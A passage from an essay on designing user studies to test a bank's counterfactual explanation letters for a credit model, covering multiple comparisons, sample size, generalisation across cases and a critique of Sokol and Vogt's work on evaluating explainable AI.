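The bank should list such serious misreadings beforehand, set a separate limit for each, and recruit extra people who are especially at risk. Similarly, when a study tests whether people can tell if a medicine is suitable for them, the FDA recommends that manufacturers include people for whom it would be unsafe. The bank could recruit people who have had someone else's debt on their record. It could also keep monitoring complaints once the letter is in use.

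Five letters also give the bank ten pairs to compare. If all the letters were equally good and the bank tested every pair at the 5% level, it would find at least one false difference nearly 30% of the time. It should name its two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. It doesn't need a stricter standard for those two, because the letter has to pass both. A letter that should fail one comparison has at most a 2.5% chance of passing it, however well it does on the other. But if the bank tried six versions and published only the best result, it should test the winner again on new people.

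A good letter is more likely to fail if it must pass two tests. But with 252 people in each group, the second test would detect the expected fall in false conclusions more than 99% of the time, so a good letter would still have close to an 80% chance of passing both. The study would need 1,260 people in total.

### What carries over to another model

If every participant reads A's letter, the study tests only that letter. B has no default, and an applicant without any cards needs the opposite advice. The bank should draw a few dozen real cases at random, write a letter for each and spread the letters across the participants. The sample will need to be larger to allow for differences between cases as well as between people.

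Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that the results of user studies tend not to hold outside the setting that produced them. The model's quality can also distort the results, because people may reject a clear explanation if they dislike the absurd decisions it describes. They propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately, then testing the whole system where people will use it. For the separate tests, a bank could check the facts in its letters by calculation and test the wording with volunteers.

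That division would save the bank a lot of work. Suppose the bank retrains its model and three cards now earn five points instead of ten. A would score only 45 with three cards, so the letter would be false, and the bank can discover this without asking anyone to read the letter. The wording about scope may still work, because people probably misread "with three cards" in much the same way however many points the cards earn.

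But Sokol and Vogt overestimate how much testing has been done with people. They suggest that new methods for producing counterfactuals need only algorithmic checks, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly on people. Yet in the later interviews about Alex's credit limit, which Sokol helped to conduct, most people misread the counterfactual. A new model may also change the kind of advice in the letters. If applicants have to make two changes at once, an earlier study of letters that recommended a single change won't show whether readers realise they must make both.
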